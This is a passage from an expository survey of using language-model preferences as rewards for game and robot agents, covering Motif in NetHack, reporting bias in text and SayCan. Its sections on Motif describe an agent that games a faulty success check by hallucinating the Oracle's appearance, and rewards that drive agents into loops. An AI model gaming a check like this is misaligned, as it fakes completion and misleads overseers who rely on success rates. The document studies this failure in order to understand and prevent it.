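A similar pattern appeared in text adventure games. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to suggest promising actions to an agent that planned several moves ahead. With a fixed language model, the agent improved quickly and then stalled, even in the simpler of two games. Letting the language model keep learning from the agent's experience prevented this. Increasing the language model's size from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters helped in the long game *Zork I*, but mainly made the results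 more variable in the simpler game.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports an even larger gap between the prior alone and the prior combined with experience. A language model proposed a description of how a small simulated world works. With a single proposal, the win rate was 8 percent in one world and 5 percent in another. After revision against data and further play, it rose to 83 and 80 percent. In a third world, the single proposal was already good, and revision barely changed the result.

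*SENSEI* (2025) comes closest to ELLM's use of a prior as a reward. A vision-language model judges which of two images is more interesting, and a network learns to turn those judgments into rewards. The agent also earns a reward for reaching states where its predictions are uncertain, much as Du and colleagues suggested. In both test environments, the agent collected more task reward during exploration than Plan2Explore, a leading method that relies on uncertainty alone.

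### Changing the pictures for a machine

In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) repeated the human-player experiment with an agent that used a machine's prior. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A vision-language model judged whether short clips of the agent's past attempts showed success, and the agent then trained more often on the promising clips. The model's judgments were never part of the reward. On the largest grid, agents succeeded in 92 percent of episodes, against 24 percent when they trained on past attempts chosen at random. On the smallest grid both methods reached 100 percent, so the prior could only speed up learning there.

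The researchers then changed only the pictures that the vision-language model saw, not the game or the agent's own observations. Swapping the objects' appearances, so that traps looked like goals, slowed learning considerably. Replacing the objects with random patterns removed the advantage over a standard method that replays surprising events. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not consistently improve on one with 1 billion.

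The agent coped with bad judgments because at least half of the attempts it learned from were drawn at random. When it learned from the start only from attempts the model favored, it never learned the task. Sharony and colleagues found that, with random draws, corrupting a quarter of the positive labels did almost no harm, but corrupting half cut success to 40 percent. Those errors were random, but an agent may tolerate fewer of the consistent errors that come from an inherited prior.

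Misleading names can have the same effect as misleading pictures. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had language models choose repeatedly among three options with different payoffs. They measured regret, the payoff lost by not choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a farming scenario, OLMo 3.1 had a regret of 0.47 when the fields were named with meaningless codes. When the best field was named "Productive Grassland" and the worst "Arid Desert", regret fell to 0.01. When those two names were swapped, it rose to 0.97, which means the model chose the worst field almost every time.

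Field names made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret, which was about 0.15 whatever the fields were called. In a harder task, recommending clothes, its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with misleading ones. This evidence is indirect, and each result averages only ten runs. Warning in the prompt that names might be misleading usually reduced regret when they were misleading and increased it when they were helpful.

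## What Llama 2's preferences taught an agent in NetHack

Motif is the most closely examined case of a language model's priors influencing an agent's behavior. Klissarov and colleagues published their prompts, lists of the events the model most and least preferred, and measurements of how the trained agents played. In NetHack, the game they used, the player descends through randomly generated dungeon levels full of monsters, traps and treasure, accompanied from the start by a pet such as a kitten or a little dog.

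People have been writing about NetHack since 1987, and Llama 2, the language model in these experiments, had clearly learned from some of that writing. When the researchers asked it about the game, it described NetHack's history, goal and dangers in detail. Another model, FLAN-T5 XXL, wrongly answered that NetHack was a first-person shooter. So some of the priors in this case are specific knowledge of NetHack rather than general common sense.

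### From game messages to a reward

NetHack displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20 percent of its screens. Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions. They collected them from agents learning to maximize the game's score, then gave 500,000 pairs of messages to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They prompted it to state what it knew about NetHack and the game's goal, analyze both messages, and pick the one more likely to lead to progress, or neither.

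They also replaced Llama 2's default system prompt, the instructions for a chat assistant that it normally receives before a conversation, with one that described it as a "helpful and honest judge" of good play. Some other prompts had led the model to invent events that weren't in the messages, and this wording helped it stick to the text.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the answers to score messages. They rescaled the scores to an average of 0, set every score below the median to 0, and divided the rest by the cube of the message's repeat count. They trained some agents on this reward alone and others on the sum of this reward and the environment reward.

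### Doors, stairs and kittens

The lists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring messages are a partial record of the model's priors. These are examples from each:

| Among the most preferred | Among the least preferred |
|---|---|
| "The door opens." | "You kick the kitten." |
| "You descend the stairs." | "Really attack Sneem?" |
| "You kill the newt!" | "You collapse under your load." |
| "You find a hidden passage." | "You swap places with your kitten." |
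| "It's a wall." | "Unknown command 'M'." |

The high scores for kills and stairs in the left column may reflect the prompt rather than an inherited prior. The standard prompt instructed Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximize the score, and gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as examples. But it didn't mention doors, hidden passages or boulders that block the way, and messages about all of these scored highly. It also didn't mention pets or characters like Sneem, who is not a monster, so the low scores for attacking them came from the model too.

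Klissarov and colleagues removed the hints from the prompt to find out how much they mattered. They still asked the model to recall the goal of NetHack and judge progress toward it, but didn't tell it what good play looks like. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still scored well. Restoring the one sentence of hints improved their scores significantly.

Some entries are hard to defend as judgments about the game. Walking into a wall achieves nothing, and swapping places with a kitten is harmless. One of Llama 2's published answers shows how such mistakes can arise. The model preferred a message about "a staircase up" and an orcish helmet to the message "It's solid stone," explaining that the staircase might let the player go deeper into the dungeon, even though it leads up. The researchers cite this answer as an example of the model anticipating progress, and finding a staircase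 may well be better than bumping into stone. Still, the model seems to have responded to the word "staircase" and missed the direction.

### Better scores without seeing the score

The agent trained only on the language-model reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on both did better still, as long as the two rewards had similar weights. As Klissarov and colleagues gave the score more weight, performance tended to fall until it was no better than with the score alone.

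The game gives points for gold and for reaching new levels, so the agent trained on the score rushed downward and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. If the score is u in r = u + p, training on the prior term p led to more u than training on u itself, because the quickest way to get the next few points left the agent in danger.

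The prior helped most when the task reward was rare. In tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents without the language-model reward never succeeded, even with a bonus for novelty, while the Motif agents made substantial progress. In the easier task of reaching the second level, the Motif agents learned faster, but the novelty-seeking agents ended with a higher success rate. Llama 2 was also much more useful as a judge than as a player, and it made no progress when the researchers had it choose the actions itself.

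The score still entered the experiment indirectly. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, point out that the captions came from agents trained on the score for a billion steps. Llama 2's preferences could only cover events that those agents had reached.

### Did the agent inherit kindness to its pet?

The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 percent of games, while the agent trained only on the language-model reward killed it in 33.4 percent, plus or minus 25.14. Klissarov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reward captured a human intuition, since most people wouldn't kill the pet unless the game forced them to. The low scores for kicking the kitten are consistent with that interpretation.

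A simpler explanation is that the score, as the researchers say, gives the agent a strong incentive to kill the pet. The agent gets points for the kill and stops the pet from killing monsters that would have earned the agent points later. The other agent never received those points, and without them even an agent that was indifferent to its pet would kill it less often.

The simpler explanation is more likely because the researchers set every score below the median to 0, so the agent was never punished for anything. Suppose opening a door scores 1.5, kicking the kitten scores −2, and the agent can reach the door only by kicking the kitten out of the way. Under the original scores, the kick and the door total −0.5, so the agent should leave the kitten alone. Once the −2 becomes 0, they total 1.5, and the agent should kick. Llama 2's preference against hurting the pet could affect the agent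 only by denying it a reward it might otherwise have received for a kill.

Llama 2's judgments may still have helped protect the pet. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" were among the best-rewarded messages, and a reward model that treated kittens like newts would have encouraged killing kittens too. The agent also had a reason to kill its pet, though a weaker one than the score-trained agent had, because it earned nothing for monsters the pet killed first. But even if the judgments did protect the pet, they needn't have come from kindness. According to *myths and facts about nethack*, a guide for players, killing a pet in combat lowers the character's luck and its standing with its god. A language model trained on such advice could learn that hurting pets is bad play.

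Training two more agents would help settle the question. One would receive a reward unrelated to pets, such as a bonus for novelty, and would show how often an indifferent agent kills its pet. The other would train on Llama 2's preferences, but with the pet's death rewarded like any other kill. If the first agent killed its pet about a third of the time, kindness would not be needed to explain the original agent's behavior. If the second killed its pet much more often than the original agent did, withholding the reward for that kill made a difference. Without these comparisons, the result is good evidence that the choice of reward changes how an agent treats its pet, but weak evidence that the agent inherited any concern for it. The wide margin suggests that the outcome varied a lot between training runs.

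### Long messages and useless armor

Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, which they thought might make the reward worse. Length has some relevance in NetHack because the game sometimes joins several messages together, so a long one can mean that more has happened. But the two answers they published suggest that Llama 2 may have preferred longer messages because it was rating how informative the text was. In both, it criticized "It's solid stone" for giving little information about the player's progress.

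Zheng and colleagues seem to have encountered the same tendency. They asked a newer model, Llama 3.1, to label single messages as helpful or unhelpful, and they specified in the prompt that "helpful" means useful for winning the game, not informative to the player. Neither team trained an agent on a reward corrected for length, so nobody has measured how this preference affects behavior. An agent might, for instance, spend extra time walking over objects because doing so produces longer messages.

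Llama 2's preferences encouraged the agent to interact with armor and weapons. This makes sense for a human player, who can put on the armor and fight with the weapons, but in this version of the task the agent had no actions for doing so. When Klissarov and colleagues stopped dividing rewards by the number of repeats, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing things it could never achieve.

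This was the same kind of distortion as the door that gives a reward every time it opens. Dividing the reward by the message count stopped the loop but didn't correct the mistaken preference, because the agent still received the full reward the first time a message about a useless item appeared.

### A request for combat

The same researchers tested how easily a user could override the model's defaults. They wrote three prompts, each asking Llama 2 to favor one kind of play and never to favor certain others. Compared with agents trained using the prompt without hints, the "Gold Collector" agent gathered 106 percent more gold, the "Descender" descended 17 percent more often, and the "Monster Slayer" killed 150 percent more monsters.

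The Monster Slayer's prompt called for agents that engage in combat, "for instance by killing monsters," and did not mention pets. Yet "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose furthest in the ranking, and Klissarov and colleagues report that the reward began to encourage attacking the pet. Such messages had been among the least rewarded under the standard prompt. Messages about missing a newt and being bitten by a jackal also rose, so the model was rewarding any fighting, whether or not the agent was winning.

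People who ask for more fighting would probably still expect the agent to spare its own dog. An inherited prior is supposed to supply unstated exceptions like this one, but here the request for more fighting removed it. The evidence is only partly direct, because the researchers measured how many monsters the agent killed but not how often it killed its pet.

Other defaults remained after the prompt changed. The Gold Collector's reward favored messages about doors even more than before, although its prompt didn't mention them. The researchers suggest that the model treated doors as likely to lead to gold.

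### The agent that hallucinated its goal

In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The environment gave a reward of 50 for standing next to her. D'Oro reports in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post about the experiment, that neither an agent trained on this reward alone nor one trained only on Llama 2's preferences ever found her. An agent trained on the sum of the two succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

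When the researchers watched the successful agent, they saw that it almost never left the first level. The environment didn't check where the agent was, only whether the Oracle's symbol appeared in a neighboring square of the display. The agent had learned to produce that symbol in another way:

1. It stayed alive for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
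2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a random creature or character from elsewhere in the game.
3. It let another monster approach and, unusually, didn't attack it.
4. It waited until the monster looked like the Oracle, at which point the environment counted the task as complete.

A reader of the post, quiet_NaN, doubted that this could work so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so if each new appearance has a 1 in 385 chance of being the Oracle, the chance of seeing her within n appearances is

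1 − (1 − 1/385)ⁿ

The chance that the Oracle has appeared reaches 30 percent at about 137 appearances. A weak character would rarely survive that many turns beside a monster. One of Motif's lead researchers looked into this objection and found that pressing Enter changed the monster's appearance without advancing the game's clock, so the monster couldn't attack. The agent could keep pressing Enter until the Oracle appeared. By the same formula, about 267 presses give it a 50 percent chance of success.

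Klissarov and colleagues named this "misalignment by composition," meaning that two rewards which each lead to acceptable behavior can lead to bad behavior when added together. The name slightly understates the fault in the task reward, which rewarded the appearance of success from the beginning. That reward did no harm alone only because the agent trained on it learned nothing. Llama 2's preferences taught the agent to survive and fight, which made it capable enough to exploit the fault. The prior therefore made an existing loophole reachable, rather than outweighing the user's goal.

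The preferences may also have pushed the agent toward the trick more directly. The most preferred messages include two prompts about whether to eat a corpse, and the hallucination starts when the agent eats a corpse. The researchers didn't test whether removing the reward for these messages would have prevented the trick.

They did test two other changes. One was a new prompt for Llama 2. They kept the same hints about good play, but asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, used the word "message" instead of "description," and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. The agent trained with this prompt went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. On the ordinary score task, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts, so a designer who compared them only on that task would have had no warning that they could lead to different behavior.

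In the other test, called oracle-sober, the agent succeeded only if it reached the Oracle while not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards with the original prompt still succeeded, though less often than in the original task. So they could learn the intended solution, but the original task's faulty check had let them learn an easier one.

Agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 completed the original Oracle task much more consistently than those trained with the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. Since the original prompt led to the hallucination trick, the larger model may have made the agent better at cheating. The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent completed the task as intended or used the trick, which the researchers discovered only by watching the agent play.

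### What later systems add

Zheng and colleagues built ONI, a system that collects the language model's judgments while the agent trains, so it doesn't need captions from an earlier agent. In NetHack, ONI matched Motif on most tasks. They also tried a much cruder reward that involved no judgment about good play. It measured the similarity between a message and the prompt, representing each as the sum of its word embeddings. This reward came close to Motif's performance when they divided it by repeat counts, but without that step its success rate was zero on all three tasks they tested.

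This weakens the case that Motif's success depended on Llama 2's detailed understanding of the game. In the first few levels, rewarding messages related to killing, gold and stairs may be enough. But the word-based reward failed when the wording of the goal mattered. Zheng and colleagues asked for one agent that collects gold but doesn't kill monsters, and another that does the opposite. The word-based reward produced two agents that behaved almost identically, while the language model's labels produced clearly different ones.

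Fine distinctions in the preferences also seem to have mattered little. ONI agents trained on helpful-or-unhelpful labels did as well as agents trained on rankings. With Llama 3.1, though not with Llama 2, a model with 8 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 70 billion.

In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3.1 to train five skills, such as exploring a level or trading with shopkeepers. They found that the game's messages alone didn't give the model enough context to judge the skills, so they added the player's statistics and how these had changed over the previous 100 steps. The changes matter because "hungry," for example, can describe a full player who has started to need food or a fainting player who has recovered slightly. Without the statistics, performance fell to about 30 percent of what it was with them.

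The prompts in *MaestroMotif* also spell out more of what the user doesn't want. They tell the model to refuse "above everything else" to anger the player's god, for example by causing thunder, and the prompt for the trading skill warns against stealing. The paper doesn't explain why these bans were needed. The first may also cover pets, since *myths and facts about nethack* says killing one in combat causes a rumble of distant thunder. But the bans have the same limitation as Llama 2's preference against kicking kittens. The researchers kept only the top 15 percent of scores for most skills, and the top 5 percent for exploration, so a forbidden act brought the agent neither reward nor penalty.

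They also replaced the Oracle task with one that requires the agent to reach the Oracle's level, explaining that players must pass through that level to win but don't have to meet her. The agent can no longer succeed by hallucinating, because that doesn't move it to another level. The new system reached the level in 29 percent of games, compared with 2 percent for a Motif agent trained for the task on language-model preferences alone.

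## Events people write about and events that happen

Llama 2 learned about NetHack from people's writing, which leaves out most of what happens in a game, such as the turns a player spends resting. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* with counts from about a trillion words of web text. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, compared with 725,000 times for "breathed", and the phrase "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

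Crashes allow a closer comparison, because there are statistics on how many really happened. Dividing the mentions by the crashes gives the last column.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text isn't limited to crashes from that year, so the last column is useful only for comparing vehicles. By that measure, a plane crash received about 18,000 times as much text as a car crash.

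Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why the frequency of events in text differs from their frequency in the world. People leave out what the reader already knows, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write about what interests people, however rare it is. Some facts a robot needs, such as that you can't grab something out of reach, hardly ever appear in writing because everyone learns them by moving around in the world.

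The share of text about an event is roughly proportional to f × w, where f is how often the event happens and w is how likely someone is to write about it when it does. A language model learns only from this product. In the coin example from *Express Your Doubts* (2025), the model's probability for "heads" should match the coin's only if whoever describes the flips always reports the outcome.

### Do language models correct for it?

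In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) estimated how often an American breathes, eats, marries or gets arrested over a lifetime. They had three models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the scores each model gave the verbs. Breathing made up 24 percent of the actions in real life but no more than about 2 percent of any model's scores. Being arrested made up 5 percent of the mentions in web text and 10 percent of the scores from RoBERTa, a model trained on web pages. The raw text counts were closer to real life than any model's scores were, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of 2.94, compared with 3.08 to 3.77 for the models.

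So these models amplified the bias, although the test exaggerates it. "The person is breathing" is an odd thing to write, and language models are trained to predict what people write.

Color is a fairer test. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because people seldom mention a color they take for granted. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors. Language models' color rankings had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the text counts, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the workers' ratings. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shape, material and size and found that larger models did no better.

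All of those models were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the color test to much larger ones in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* Text counts alone identify the most typical color for 36.3 percent of the objects. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, identified it for 64.9 percent after seeing five worked examples. For objects with a single typical color, PaLM and the largest GPT-3 both exceeded 80 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for the text counts. As PaLM grew from 8 billion parameters to 540 billion, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, and its correlation with the text counts fell slightly. But the largest PaLM scored only 42.6 percent without the examples, so its default answers understated what it had learned about color.

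Results for newer models are mixed. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) studied models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families as they put their own internal representations into words. The more unevenly an object's colors appeared in text, the more likely the models were to show a color bias, but this unevenness predicted individual errors only a little better than chance. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026), two Qwen models answered "warm" to a four-way question about color and scored 25 percent, the same as guessing. A third Qwen model and three frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 92 and 100 percent. Writers overuse words for warm colors, which may explain the failure, but the two failing models also used the fewest parameters per word of the six tested.

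These tests measure factual knowledge, and any current chat model can correctly rank breathing as more common than murder. A grader has to judge which of two events shows more progress. There may be no fact that settles this, and stories tend to show progress through fights, discoveries and rescues. A model could therefore get every frequency right and still undervalue waiting, checking and maintaining.

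### From text to reward

What people choose to write about affects a reward most directly when the reward is itself a text probability. *FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) connected a vision model to a language model and used the likelihood of the user's instruction, given the agent's observations, as the reward. This reward was higher for the desired behavior than for several similar but wrong ones. For a fixed instruction, the general rarity of its words is the same in every episode, so it can't change which policy is best. But the likelihood also depends on whether people would describe such a scene in those words. Few people who see a kitchen write that the stove is off, so an agent told to make sure the stove is off might receive little reward for succeeding.

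Image captions are another source of bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people who caption images tend to leave out positions, counts, what came before or after, and what is absent. Under ordinary instructions, only 2 captions in 100 contained a real negation. A prevented loss is easy to leave out because it didn't happen. A quiet turn spent resting in NetHack usually produces no message, so a reward like Motif's has nothing to score.

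Some systems are designed to favor interesting events. *OMNI* (2023) had GPT-3 choose training tasks that people would find interesting, and the reward in *SENSEI* peaks at moments such as picking up a key or opening a drawer. This makes sense when an agent needs to explore what it can do, but less so when its job is to keep things running.

### A robot that checks the pipes

Suppose a robot looks after an empty house. Each morning it can either check the pipes or dust the shelves. A check prevents any leak that day. Without one, a leak occurs on 5 percent of days and costs the owner 10. Dusting is worth 0.2. If a day with a check counts as 0, a day of dusting is worth

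0.2 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.3

so the owner wants the robot to check the pipes every day.

The language model compares captions. "The robot checks the pipes. They are dry" is not much of an achievement, and the model prefers the dusted shelves 55 percent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, dusting then earns 0.2 more than checking. On days with a leak, the caption is "The robot stops the flood and saves the carpet". The model likes this and scores it 1 above checking. A day of dusting now earns

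0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25

and a day with a check earns 0. The robot dusts every day, and it profits from leaks that it could have prevented.

A large enough penalty for leaks would still teach the robot to check the pipes. Suppose the flood caption scores −x. Dusting then earns 0.2 − 0.05x, which is worse than checking only if x is more than 4. A difference that large would require the language model to choose the dry pipes over the flood in more than 98 percent of comparisons. A slight bias toward rescues or a few careless labels would prevent that. Motif's rule of setting every score below the median to 0 would remove the penalty entirely.

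A robot that reports every drip it finds might score lower than one that never looks. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) had six chat models rate press freedom in 180 countries. Every model rated most countries lower than experts did, and the gap was largest for the freest countries. The researchers suspect the gap arises because a free press publishes more about its own problems, though they didn't test this. If they are right, reporting drips could lower the robot's score in the same way.

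### Striking events and stock scenes

A grader may overrate an event because it is striking, or because it is a stock scene that appears in countless stories and therefore sounds right. These two effects often pull in opposite directions:

| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| **Striking** | Winning a fight: both effects raise the score | Finding a new use for a tool: strikingness raises the score, unfamiliarity lowers it |
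| **Dull** | Opening a door: familiarity raises the score, dullness lowers it | Checking a pipe: both effects lower the score |

The best evidence that familiarity affects a reward comes from chatbots. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models built for training chatbots to score every item in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More common English words scored higher in eight of them. This could be because pleasant words are common, but the link remained in five models after the researchers controlled for pleasantness. When they asked for the worst thing ever, it remained in eight.

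The same study gives some hint that reward models undervalue the obvious. Volunteers on a ranking website put "Breathing" about 17th among more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, while the reward models put it 321st on average. That is still in the top 5 percent, but the models mostly gave their highest ranks to things like hope, happiness and unconditional love.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found a related effect, in which models judging whether one sentence follows from another made more mistakes when word frequency was a poor guide to the answer. An agent's reward will probably favor the striking event if the prompt asks which is more interesting, and the stock scene if it asks which is more typical of good play.

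### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have measured reporting bias in a trained agent. *SENSEI* comes close, but it didn't compare GPT-4's judgments of what is interesting with what mattered to a user or with how often events appear in text.

Researchers could use the house with the pipes as a test. The robot would have four chores of equal value to the owner, each with a caption from a different cell of the table. Researchers would use a language model whose training text is public, so they could count how often the text describes each event. They would also ask people to rate how striking the events are. They would swap the captions between chores from run to run, in case one chore is easier to learn. After training agents on the model's preferences, they would count how often the agents do each chore and compare the results with those of agents trained on the owner's true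 values.

If agents preferred the chores with striking captions, that would be evidence for the first effect, and if they preferred the common ones, that would be evidence for the second. The researchers could then make the dullest chore prevent a loss and increase the loss until the agents switched to that chore. The loss at which they switched would show how much damage the bias can do before the reward corrects it.

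### Pictures, measurements and better questions

Images contain some of the information that writers leave out. In the color test, Paik and colleagues fitted a small network to the internal representations of several models. For CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.64, compared with about 0.55 for the best text-only models. Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained on images did better, though these models still showed reporting bias.

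But a model shown an image can still answer from habit. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on counterintuitive images, and most of them named objects' colors correctly only around 30 percent of the time. Kamath and colleagues asked models to choose the one true caption from four that each said what an object was *not*. GPT-4o was right 22 percent of the time, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing, although it scored over 90 percent on positions. OpenAI's later o1 model reached 65 percent. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the results suggest that a grader shown an image of a dry floor may still not give credit for the absence of a flood.

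Designers can also supply measured frequencies. Gordon and Schubert tried to extract the frequencies of everyday events from text, inferring from "I hadn't slept in days", for example, that people normally sleep at least daily. Direct measurements are more reliable. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) had language-model agents simulate people's daily routines. Giving the agents survey data on how people spend their time raised the correlation with real routines from 0.53 to 0.91. During a heatwave, which the survey data didn't cover, it rose from 0.35 to 0.84. Without the data, the agents spent much of the day on biological needs and hardly worked, an error that newsworthiness doesn't explain.

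Correct frequencies don't tell an agent what matters, however. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) counts events in the environment instead of in text and pays the agent

1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) is how often the agent has reached the new state and N(c) is how often it has seen that kind of change. The counts are accurate, but the reward still favors rare changes. Checking a dry pipe changes nothing, so the robot would soon earn almost nothing for it.

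A prompt could instead ask what would probably have happened without the action and how large the loss would have been. For the pipe check, the right answer is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 for dusting. There is some indirect evidence that asking directly helps. When Kamath and colleagues told people to mention what was absent from an image, the share of captions with a real negation rose from 2 to 52 percent. Asking people for one kind of information didn't lead them to include the others, so a prompt would probably have to mention prevented losses explicitly.

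The answers could have their own reporting bias. When Shwartz and Choi asked GPT-2 what happened after a man received a parking ticket, two versions of the model answered that he was arrested. A grader with the same bias toward dramatic events might put the chance of a leak at 50 percent, which would make each check worth 5. The robot would then check dry pipes when it had a more valuable job to do. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, and a designer who knows the real leak rate can put it in the prompt.

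## Actions that sound right but cannot be done

A grader that knows exactly how often pipes leak can still favor a repair that the robot can't make. Suppose the house robot finds a leak. It has one weak gripper and can't leave the building. The captions that a language model might have to judge differ in three ways:

| Caption | Makes sense in text | Physics allows it | This robot can do it here |
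|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot mops up the puddle" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The robot shuts the valve in the street" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The robot wrings every drop out of the towel" | Yes | No | No |
| "The robot pushes the tap shut with a saucepan" | Barely | Yes | Yes |

Textual plausibility is how likely a caption sounds from its words alone. Feasibility is whether this robot can do what the caption describes, in this house.

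An infeasible action, like the impossible goals in Crafter, earns no reward and does no harm by itself. It causes problems when the grader counts a failed attempt as a success, or rewards steps toward something the agent can never finish, as Llama 2 did with unusable armor in NetHack. A grader can also score the saucepan trick too low because the caption sounds odd, and then the agent may never learn the only action that works.

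### What sentence tests measure

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested what language models learn about events from text alone. In their main test, they swapped the two nouns in a sentence and checked whether the model gave the sensible version a higher probability. Both versions contain the same words, so a model can't succeed just by noticing an unusual word.

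In 128 of the pairs, a person acts on an object, and swapping the nouns usually produces something impossible, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher." In another 129 pairs, both nouns are people or animals, and the swap produces something unlikely but possible, such as "The boy tutored the nanny" instead of "The nanny tutored the boy." The researchers compared the results with plausibility ratings from 658 people. Guessing would give 50 percent.

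| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |

The unlikely events were harder for people to judge too. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 0.38 for the unlikely events, compared with 0.78 for the impossible ones. But the models' accuracy fell by an average of 18 points from the impossible events to the unlikely ones, while people's fell by only 5. Larger models did better on the unlikely events. All five models date from 2023 or earlier and none is a chat model, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would answer if asked directly.

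The high scores on impossible events may also overstate how well the models tell possible events from impossible ones. Most of these sentences break the same rule, that lifeless things don't buy or teach, although Kauf and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the difference between the two kinds of pair. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used harder contrasts, and under some conditions every model tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", which is impossible but ends in a word more closely related to cars, than to the same sentence ending in "explorer", which is unlikely but possible.

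Even a perfect score on pairs of plausible and impossible sentences wouldn't show that a model knows the rules of an environment. Each pair has one right answer because laptops don't buy teachers anywhere, but whether an agent can put on armor depends on which actions its designers gave it. Suppose one version of NetHack has an action for wearing armor and another doesn't. The sentence "The agent puts on the armor" has the same probability in both, so a grader that relies on this probability is wrong about one of them. The grader has to learn which actions are available from the prompt, from images or from experience in the environment.

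Xiong and colleagues call this problem the "prior-dynamics mismatch" and designed PriorZero to address it. The language model influences only the first move of each search. For later moves, the planner relies on a separate network that has learned what actions do, because the simulated states have no text for the language model to read.

### Multiplying "useful" by "possible"

The standard answer to this problem is SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. They noticed that a language model asked for help with a spilled drink might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot doesn't have one or can't use it. A model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple might suggest buying one at a nearby store.

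SayCan gives the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model estimates how likely each description is to be the right next step for the user's request. The robot can't choose the trip to the store because it isn't on the list, but the language model still has no information about whether an apple is in view.

A second network supplies that information by estimating, from the robot's current observation, the chance that each skill will succeed. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed. With no discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability of success.

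SayCan then multiplies the two estimates:

P(skill makes progress) ∝ P(skill is the right step) × P(skill succeeds)

The product follows from assuming that a failed skill makes no progress. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, adds it to the prompt and repeats this until "done" scores highest.

Suppose the robot has to clean up a spilled drink, and the vacuum cleaner is almost too heavy for its arm:

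| Skill | Right step | Succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vacuum cleaner | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Use the sponge | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The language model alone would choose the vacuum cleaner, but multiplying its probability for each action by the estimated chance of success favors the sponge. The order reverses because the sponge is eight times as likely to succeed, while the vacuum cleaner is only two and a half times as likely to be the right step. On 101 real kitchen tasks, including the success estimates nearly doubled the robot's performance.

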